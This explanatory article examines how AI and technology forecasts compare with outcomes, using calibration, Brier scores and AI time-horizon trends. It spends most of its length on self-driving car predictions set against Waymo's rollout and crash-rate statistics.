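# AI forecasts and trend inputs that came in slower than their stated ranges

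## What does it mean for an AI forecast to come in slower than its range?

AI forecasting assigns dates, quantities and probabilities to what artificial intelligence will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The forecasts come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, company executives, and models that project trends in hardware and software. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

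Much of the commentary on AI forecasts holds that forecasters keep underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that nearly everyone's were too slow, including those of superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The gap was starkest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces the same pattern back more than a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2021–2023 forecasting contest in which AI scores on competition mathematics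 were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions.

In other cases, by contrast, progress was slower than somebody expected. These include self-driving cars, household and humanoid robots, some physical tasks in surveys of machine learning researchers, the falling cost of transistors, and a few forecasts about software. But almost any development is slower or faster than somebody expected, so this claim needs some definitions before it can be tested.

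### Ranges for dates and ranges for trends

A careful date forecast gives the years by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The stated range runs from the first of these years to the last. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will happen within that range, and a 10% chance on each side.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers that used this format. One question was about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, so the stated range runs from 2066 to 2216. If labour were still not fully automated in 2150, the forecast would not have come in slower than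 its range.

The survey asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by a given year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but researchers who gave dates had medians roughly 29% nearer than those who gave probabilities, after adjustment for factors such as region and seniority. Question wording alone can therefore make progress seem somewhat late, because asking for dates produces earlier forecasts.

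Forecast ranges cover different probabilities, so any count of misses has to take their width into account. Some ranges run from 10% to 90%, but the survey's best-known chart shows 25% to 75% intervals. Half of all events should fall outside those intervals even if the researchers were perfectly calibrated.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) includes a forecast of a speed instead of a date, made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The forecast is of how quickly the "time horizon" doubles. This is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures it. The median forecast was a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. A longer doubling time means slower progress, since nine months per doubling gives 1.3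 doublings a year and 2.5 months gives 4.8. The trend would therefore have been slower than its range only if doublings had taken more than nine months. On the dates Todd gives, the horizon at 80% reliability rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to three hours by April 2026, or a little under four months per doubling. That is within the range and faster than the median.

Other modellers give a middle value and a spread. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, for the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Its median is 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, with a standard deviation of 0.40 on the log scale. These values imply an 80% range of 0.55 to 1.54, which means efficiency multiplies by between 1.7 and 4.6 each year.

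Monte Carlo models take these ranges as inputs. Such a model draws one value at random from each range, calculates the arrival date those values imply, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting dates is the forecast's range.

A slow input can therefore delay a forecast's date by years. Jurkovic's central guess was that a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a leading company's best engineer at coding while being much faster and cheaper, would need a time horizon of about 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, a thousandfold increase. If every doubling takes equally long and the count starts in March 2025, the tenth finishes in spring 2027 at 2.5 months per doubling, in late 2028 at 4.5 months, and in autumn 2032 at nine. The actual model also lets doublings speed up or slow down. Changing the doubling time alone moves the date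 by more than five years, so a slower-than-expected trend in hardware costs, for example, can matter as much as a missed date.

### Misses, and why a lone date cannot have one

An early miss is an event that happens before the lower end of its stated range. A late miss is an event that has not happened by the upper end, or a trend that ran slower than the low end of its range of growth rates. An event that happens between the 50% date and the upper end is later than the median but still inside the range. Four in ten well-calibrated forecasts should turn out this way, though critics often mistake them for failures.

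Sometimes a measurement is too imprecise to show whether a forecast was too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having forecast in January that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20% and 80% points. By March Cotra thought this far too low and guessed more than 100 hours, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours. The measurement alone would not have justified the revision, but Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as agents completing well-specified projects that would take a person weeks, and the revision was probably sound.

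A point forecast is a single date or value without a range. Executives' promises usually take this form, and they are hard to score because nobody knows how confident the speaker was in the date. Suppose an executive promises a product "by 2020" and it is still missing in 2021. If the speaker was 90% confident in the date, that is a late miss. If the speaker was 50% confident, missing the date was as likely as meeting it, and at 10% a miss was to be expected. If the year was a target to motivate the staff, there was no forecast to test.

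A well-informed forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one if no one has specified which point of the distribution to forecast, because each error measure rewards a different point. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. An expert knew the process that generated the prices and gave the true average each day, an "optimist" always answered 5, and a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's average absolute error was slightly lower than the expert's (0.96 versus 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error.

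Projects can overrun by far more than they can finish early, so the most likely date usually falls before the median. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) use an invented product whose time to failure has an average of 6.0 months and a median of 5.7. The most likely failure time is five months, but about 62% of failures come after that. Even a forecaster who knew the process perfectly would look too early more than six times in ten if they named the single most likely month. Taggart and colleagues also prove that when some events have not happened yet (statisticians call this censoring), evaluators can still soundly score forecasts of medians and ranges, but not forecasts of the average.

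This confusion affected news coverage of *AI 2027*, although the forecast had at no stage come in slower than its range. The title came from one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive. Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old most-likely year with newer medians and reported the difference as a delay. The group had moved its dates later, but by less than the headlines implied. It then moved them earlier again, and by November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected an AI researcher in 2027 that a company would prefer to the best human team.

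A single date is more useful if the forecaster adds a range or says whether it is an earliest or latest date. Todd suggests that anyone who had read AI company leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well recently. That is probably true, but Todd supplied the range afterwards, so the leaders deserve no credit for it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews dated predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks labelled in advance as either "no earlier than" or "by" a given year. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon, and a "by" prediction only if it comes too late.

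### How many misses a fair record contains

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 30 date forecasts, each with a 10% to 90% range. About 24 events should fall inside their ranges, about three should come early and about three should come late. Those three late misses alone are not evidence of poor calibration. The number of late misses also varies by chance. If the 30 events are independent, there is about a 7% chance of six or more late misses and about a 4% chance of none.

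AI forecasts are unlikely to be independent of one another. Ten forecasts about ten household chores may all depend on whether robot hands improve. If the hands improve more slowly than expected, all ten forecasts will come in late, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The same caution applies to evidence of underestimation. Todd scored five forecasts against their stated intervals and found that three landed inside and two were much too slow. If those were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more of five about a quarter of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on an event that happens once.

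A forecaster can also appear well calibrated by giving a wide range. If a range runs past 2050, nobody can show that the event came later than the range until 2050 has passed. Lifland's range may well have reflected honest uncertainty, but a forecaster who wanted to avoid embarrassment would choose a similar one.

The Brier score is harder to game in this way. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

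$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on that question, while one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

A date forecast can be given a Brier score by turning each of its three points into a yes-or-no question about whether the event has happened by that date. If the event comes after the range, the answer is no at all three dates, and the squared errors of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81 average about 0.36. If it comes before the range, the answer is yes at all three, and the average is the same. An event inside the range scores 0.09. Because squaring removes the sign of each error, a Brier score can show that a set of forecasts was bad but not whether the events came early or late. Detecting a lean requires comparing the number of early and late misses.

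### Demonstration, feasibility and deployment

Judging whether a forecast came in slower than its range requires agreement on what counts as the event happening, and disputes about machines in the physical world are often about that definition. A forecast may be about a demonstration, in which the system does the task at least once, perhaps under favorable conditions. It may be about feasibility, which in the researcher surveys means that a best-resourced lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Or it may be about deployment, meaning regular use by paying customers.

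A technology can take decades to go from demonstration to wide use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. In 2026 Brooks took a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco, where the company had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks thinks people see the pace of research and expect the same pace from factories, supply chains and customer support.

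Whether a forecast came in slower than its range can depend on which event it is taken to predict. In an invented example, a forecaster in January 2016 gives "robots that make hotel beds" a 10% chance by the end of 2018, 50% by the end of 2021 and 90% by the end of 2025. A university lab films a robot making one bed in 2017. By 2023 the richest labs could build a dependable bed-making robot within a year, but none tries. In December 2026 no hotel is paying for one. As a forecast of a demonstration, this was an early miss. As a forecast of feasibility, it was late against the median but inside its range, and as a forecast of deployment, it was a late miss. Both sides of the argument over AI progress could cite the same forecast. Feasibility is the hardest of the three to check, because if no lab tries to build the robot, no one observes when it became possible.

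A similar problem arises in software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. The same forecast could therefore be accurate for test scores but too early for useful work.

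Even whether a system has been deployed can be disputed. Brooks eventually had to add a "hemming and hawing" verdict to the scorecard for cases where the predicted thing appears to have arrived but people the company does not mention are still helping to run it.

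## What dates were given for self-driving cars, and what had arrived by then?

Between 2015 and 2019, executives and journalists gave many dates for the arrival of self-driving cars, most of them between 2017 and 2021. The promised cars were usually "driverless", meaning that nobody inside could take over, though remote staff might still help. By late 2026, people in about 15 American cities could hail a driverless taxi, or robotaxi. The service arrived later than most forecasts had said, and on a far smaller scale.

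### The dates that companies gave

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the best-known dates. In December 2015 he told *Fortune* that complete autonomy was about two years away. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

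Older car makers soon followed. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would launch a commercial robotaxi service in big cities in 2019. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, said in early 2018 that it would open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that year. It then announced orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans.

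The Baidu, Lyft, *Business Insider* and Honda rows below come from a 2021 Gizmodo review. The other rows come from the companies' announcements and their executives' public remarks. A "safety driver" is an employee who sits at the wheel, ready to take over.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | Due | What existed then | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that a person had to supervise | Not by mid-2026 |
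| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York untouched | End of 2017 | No such drive | An owner reported a supervised drive from Los Angeles to South Carolina, with no takeovers, eight years late |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None | Not yet; first paid rides in June 2025, with an employee aboard |
| Wang Jin of Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Taxi trials with safety drivers | Not yet; Baidu runs robotaxis instead |
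| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel, in ride-hailing | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers | Never; Ford closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Trials with safety drivers | Not yet |
| *Business Insider*, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road, not all fully autonomous | 2020 | No fully autonomous car on sale | Not yet |
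| Honda, 2017 | A car that drives itself in some conditions, with a person on call | 2020 | No such Honda | March 2021 |
| GM, November 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | June 2022, in San Francisco; halted in 2023 |
| Waymo, early 2018 | A driverless service for the public in Phoenix | 2018 | A taxi service with safety drivers | October 2020 |
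| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Up to 82,000 more vehicles, 20,000 of them enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Several hundred vehicles | Not yet; 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 |

None of the eleven came with a range or a numerical probability, so strictly none can be a late miss. Musk's 2019 forecast comes closest. He said the million robotaxis would come "next year for sure", which implies a probability of at least 90% if he meant it. Read that way, the forecast was a large late miss, since Tesla gave no robotaxi rides until 2025. Waymo's orders were much less of a commitment, because buying 4,000 vehicles is consistent with an order for "up to" 82,000.

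Most of these forecasters were also selling the product. From October 2016 Tesla charged customers for a package called Full Self-Driving, which was to become autonomous through later software updates. Established car makers worried more about looking old-fashioned. In Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, the Bernstein analyst Max Warburton describes executives who heard day after day that they were dinosaurs about to be disrupted, until it wore them down. A company in that position benefits immediately from announcing a date, while the consequences of missing it come years later, often under a different chief executive.

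Honda came closest to meeting its date, partly because it promised the least capable car. Engineers grade automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such person within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Honda promised Level 3 and was about three months late. Waymo promised Level 4 in one metropolitan area and was 21 months late. *Business Insider* expected cars that could handle any situation on the road to appear in 2019, and nobody has built one. The more general the promised car, the longer the delay in these three cases, though they are too few to establish a rule.

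By 2019, Ford had backed away from its promise for 2021. Its chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that year that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". According to Autocar, the head of Argo AI said the coming car would work only in one part of a city, would have a limited top speed and would not be for sale.

Forecasts in the press were no more careful. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) cites predictions that experts were making in the press as late as 2017, of 10 million self-driving cars on American roads by 2020 and more than 65 million, a quarter of all the country's cars, by 2030. To meet the 2030 forecast alone, Waymo would have to grow its fleet about 14,000-fold in four years.

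### Forecasts from people with no car to sell

Outsiders generally did better, though few of them gave full ranges either. In a 2017 report quoted by Gizmodo, the consultants McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would "probably appear" within five years. They expected the vehicles to work only in particular areas at first and warned that proving them safe might take years. All of this was right. Three years later, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in a limited area of the Phoenix suburbs. However, consultants have some stake in these forecasts because car makers are their clients, and "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 90%.

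In *Five More Years*, a post from February 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander put an 80% chance on an average person being able to hail a self-driving car in at least one American city by 2023. He put a 30% chance on this being possible in at least five of the ten largest cities, and 30% on an average person being able to buy a self-driving car for under $100,000. Only the first happened by then, so his average Brier score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.07, against 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three related questions are a small sample, but an amateur with no inside information had judged the state of the industry better than the people running it. The five-city forecast came true in 2026, when Waymo was carrying passengers in six of the ten largest cities.

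In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published "no earlier than" dates for driverless taxis, and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reviews them as of mid-2026. Brooks predicted driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and passed ten in 2026, so the first date held. Brooks now considers the second safe, because Waymo would have to serve about five times as many cities by the end of 2027 to break it. Brooks also predicted that a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area of one major city, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo's customers in San Francisco would probably say that they have had this for years, but Brooks leaves the prediction open because Waymo's cars still rely on remote human help. Under the usual definition of driverless,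 which allows such help, the 2032 date was at least eight years too late.

Once the early dates had failed, some journalists overcorrected. *Autocar* wrote in 2019 that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix. If that meant the first service elsewhere would arrive between 2029 and 2039, it was too late, because San Francisco had paid driverless rides by 2022. In 2020 *Business Insider*, which had predicted the 10 million cars, suggested that total autonomy could be decades off. It may well be, but that October Waymo let the public ride in cars with nobody at the wheel.

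### What arrived

Waymo launched its Phoenix service in December 2018, as promised, but with safety drivers. During 2019 it offered driverless rides to a select group of riders in the suburb of Chandler, and in October 2020 it opened them to the general public there. Growth was slow at first, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023.

Waymo's ridership then rose quickly. Quartz reported 100,000 paid trips a week in August 2024, up from 50,000 that May. Weekly trips reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026. The first doubling took about three months and the last took eleven, so percentage growth slowed, although the company was adding more weekly trips each month than before. Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total.

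In late 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made a new point forecast, telling the public to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026 (quoted in Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). This was much more cautious than the forecasts of a decade earlier. If ridership had kept doubling every eleven months, it would have reached a million trips a week in late February 2027, two months after the target.

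Waymo's weekly total did not keep doubling. In November 2026 the company was still giving it as "over half a million", and Alphabet gave no weekly figure in its July or October earnings calls. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, has published a forecast of the number Alphabet will report in early 2027, with a median of 650,000 and a 10% to 90% range of 510,000 to 880,000. It therefore gives Waymo less than a 10% chance of reporting a million.

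Even that median may be a little high. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo was already giving 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. It bases this largely on Waymo's driverless miles, which rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, but Waymo drove many of those extra miles without a rider. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and that nearly 48% of the miles had no rider aboard. September was a record month, at about 357,000 rides a week, but that was only 8% above April's peak of 330,000. If California supplied about 330,000 of the 500,000 weekly rides in spring, rides in all other states must have doubled by autumn for the national total to reach 700,000, or grown by about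 14% for it to reach 550,000.

The number of cities Waymo served grew faster than its ridership. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. By late October it served 15 American cities, with another 15 "up next", according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Counts differ because some reporters merge neighbouring cities; CNN, for example, counted 13 operating areas in November. In February Waymo had said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By October it had added nine. Whether that puts it behind schedule depends on whether "laying the groundwork" meant starting service in those cities in 2026 or only preparing for it.

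City counts also make the service look more widespread than it is, because most of the cars are in three places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, together about two thirds of the fleet. Denver and San Antonio had dozens each. Waymo did not open rides to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa until 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

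Each car also makes fewer trips than Waymo expected in 2018, when it said that 20,000 Jaguars could handle about a million trips on a typical day, or 50 per car. Half a million trips a week across 4,488 vehicles comes to about 16 per car per day. Some of those vehicles are testing or in the depot, so the working cars average more than 16, but probably not three times as many. There is also no sign of profit yet. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses.

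GM's Cruise was for a time Waymo's main American rival. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years later than GM had forecast. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. The next month, Musk said Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year. At the end of the year, it was operating in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car that carried customers. Since January 2026, some Austin rides have had nobody in the front seats. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that every Tesla robotaxi still had either a human driver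 inside or a chase car behind it. Rides with only a chase car count as driverless under the usual definition, but needing a second car and driver makes the service more like a test than a business.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, uses a vehicle designed without a steering wheel, much like the one Ford had promised. Zoox began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. In San Francisco, according to Brooks, its service area in mid-2026 was still much smaller than Waymo's, and its rides were not really available to the public.

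China's operators are closer to Waymo in scale. Baidu never sold the consumer car that Wang Jin had forecast, but in August 2022 it won permission to charge for rides with no human driver in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. By the end of October 2025 its service, Apollo Go, was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, which Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide, two smaller Chinese companies, each had several hundred robotaxis around then.

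### Freeways

Waymo kept its passengers off freeways for its first five years of public driverless service. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to suspend them twice. It first suspended them in May 2026, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July.

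The second stop was still in force in late November. Two incidents led to it, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an imminent hazard and banned them from 11 November until Waymo can show that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars still run on ordinary streets.

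The first pause seems to have reduced Waymo's ridership. Hubbard estimates that California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose 24% in September as freeway access returned. Summer demand may explain part of the dip. If the second pause has a similar effect, it will reduce ridership in the months that determine whether Waymo gets near a million trips a week.

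Reversals also make forecasts harder to score, because most forecasters who give a date assume that an event will last once it has happened. A 2020 prediction that the public would be riding driverless cars on American freeways by the end of 2025 was right, but a prediction that they would be doing so at the end of 2026 will probably be wrong.

### How late were the forecasts?

The verdict on Musk's first forecast and Ford's depends heavily on what counts as arrival. Self-driving cars could be said to have arrived once anyone runs a driverless service open to the public anywhere, or only once they are in ordinary use in most cities. Brooks's threshold of 50 of the 100 biggest US cities is a reasonable test of the second definition.

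Musk's two-year forecast ran out in December 2017. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix 34 months later, so on the first reading the forecast was nearly three years too early. On the second reading, it was at least nine years too early, because it had still not come true by December 2026.

Ford's date was the end of 2021. On the first reading, the event came almost 15 months earlier, so Ford was too cautious about the industry, even though the public never rode in Ford's own cars without a safety driver. On the second reading, the event is almost five years overdue.

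Those second figures are minimums, since the event has not happened yet. Waymo added nine cities in the eight months to October 2026. At that rate it would reach 50 cities in mid-2029, which would make Ford's date about seven and a half years too early and Musk's about eleven and a half. The rate could easily rise, because Waymo has borrowed $5 billion to expand and has rivals in several cities. It could also fall if regulators elsewhere follow California's approach to construction zones.

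## Why did driverless services come years after driverless demonstrations?

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove themselves for about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of that project, did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020. By 2015 the cars already drove well on most trips, but they had an operator to take over on the rest, and a driverless car has to handle those trips on its own.

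### How rare the failures have to be

According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, the United States had one reported crash for every 530,000 miles driven in 2013, one reported injury for every 1.3 million and one death for every 92 million.

A test car that would crash once in every 1,000 five-mile trips if its operator never intervened would almost certainly get through a 50-mile demonstration. Without the operator, however, it would crash once every 5,000 miles on average, about 100 times as often as human drivers report crashes. To match human drivers, its makers would have to eliminate about 99% of its failures, and the last to be fixed would be those engineers had seen least often.

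The freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars had trouble with in spring 2026 are a good example. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the cars could enter these zones at speed because they failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports about 27 million driverless miles in those two areas from April to June, or roughly two million per incident, which would take someone who drives 10,000 miles a year about 200 years.

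Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once because they run the same software. Five of the incidents happened on a single day, 19 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

### Why test driving could not settle the question

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as people. If the death rate is $F$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-Fn}$ when $F$ is tiny. For 95% confidence, $n$ has to be so large that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

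$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google had 55 cars at the time.

That is the easiest version of the test, since it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is actually safer than people takes much longer:

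| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But no company would have 10,000 driverless cars on the road before it had permission to run a service, so the best evidence of safety would come too late to inform the decision to grant that permission.

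*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this calculation considers only miles. Nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. This approach is more realistic, though the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Waymo did not wait for 275 million miles either before opening its public service in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, quotes figures showing that Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year. The RAND result therefore cannot explain the 2020 date by itself, but it does help explain why Waymo started so small, since a company that cannot prove its cars safe in advance can at least limit how many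 people they might hurt. In 2024 Waymo drove 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix.

Before opening a service, Waymo relies on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests and simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations on its own product, but they cover fatal crashes, which are too rare to test on the road.

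Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and, at nearly four million a week, passed the RAND distance of 275 million in early July. But it has not shown that those miles were free of deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death through June, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which Waymo had not obtained a police report. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers on comparable streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo drove. Zero fatal crashes would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, but three would be weak evidence, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human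 drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

### What the crash studies found

Injuries are common enough to compare properly. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's researchers sorted the crashes that the company must report to NHTSA into 11 types and compared their rates with those of police-reported human crashes on surface streets in the same areas. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all its miles through June 2026.

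Teoh and two colleagues at IIHS used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. Operators have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving all operators between 2021 and 2024, they counted 159 as reportable to the police or possibly so. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

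| Study | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
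| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The two studies' estimates of the reduction in injuries are within a percentage point of each other, but this is partly luck. Waymo's human benchmark is two and a half times as high as the IIHS one, because Waymo adds an estimate of injuries that drivers never reported and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate for its own cars is also higher, because it counts any alleged injury, however slight. Both choices are defensible, and a large reduction found by such different methods is better evidence than either study alone.

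The reduction also varied widely between cities. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, though that comparison is based on very few crashes. The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%.

Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several operators. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when there were people in the car. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags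 go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injuries. This suggests that most of the reduction in crashes is real.

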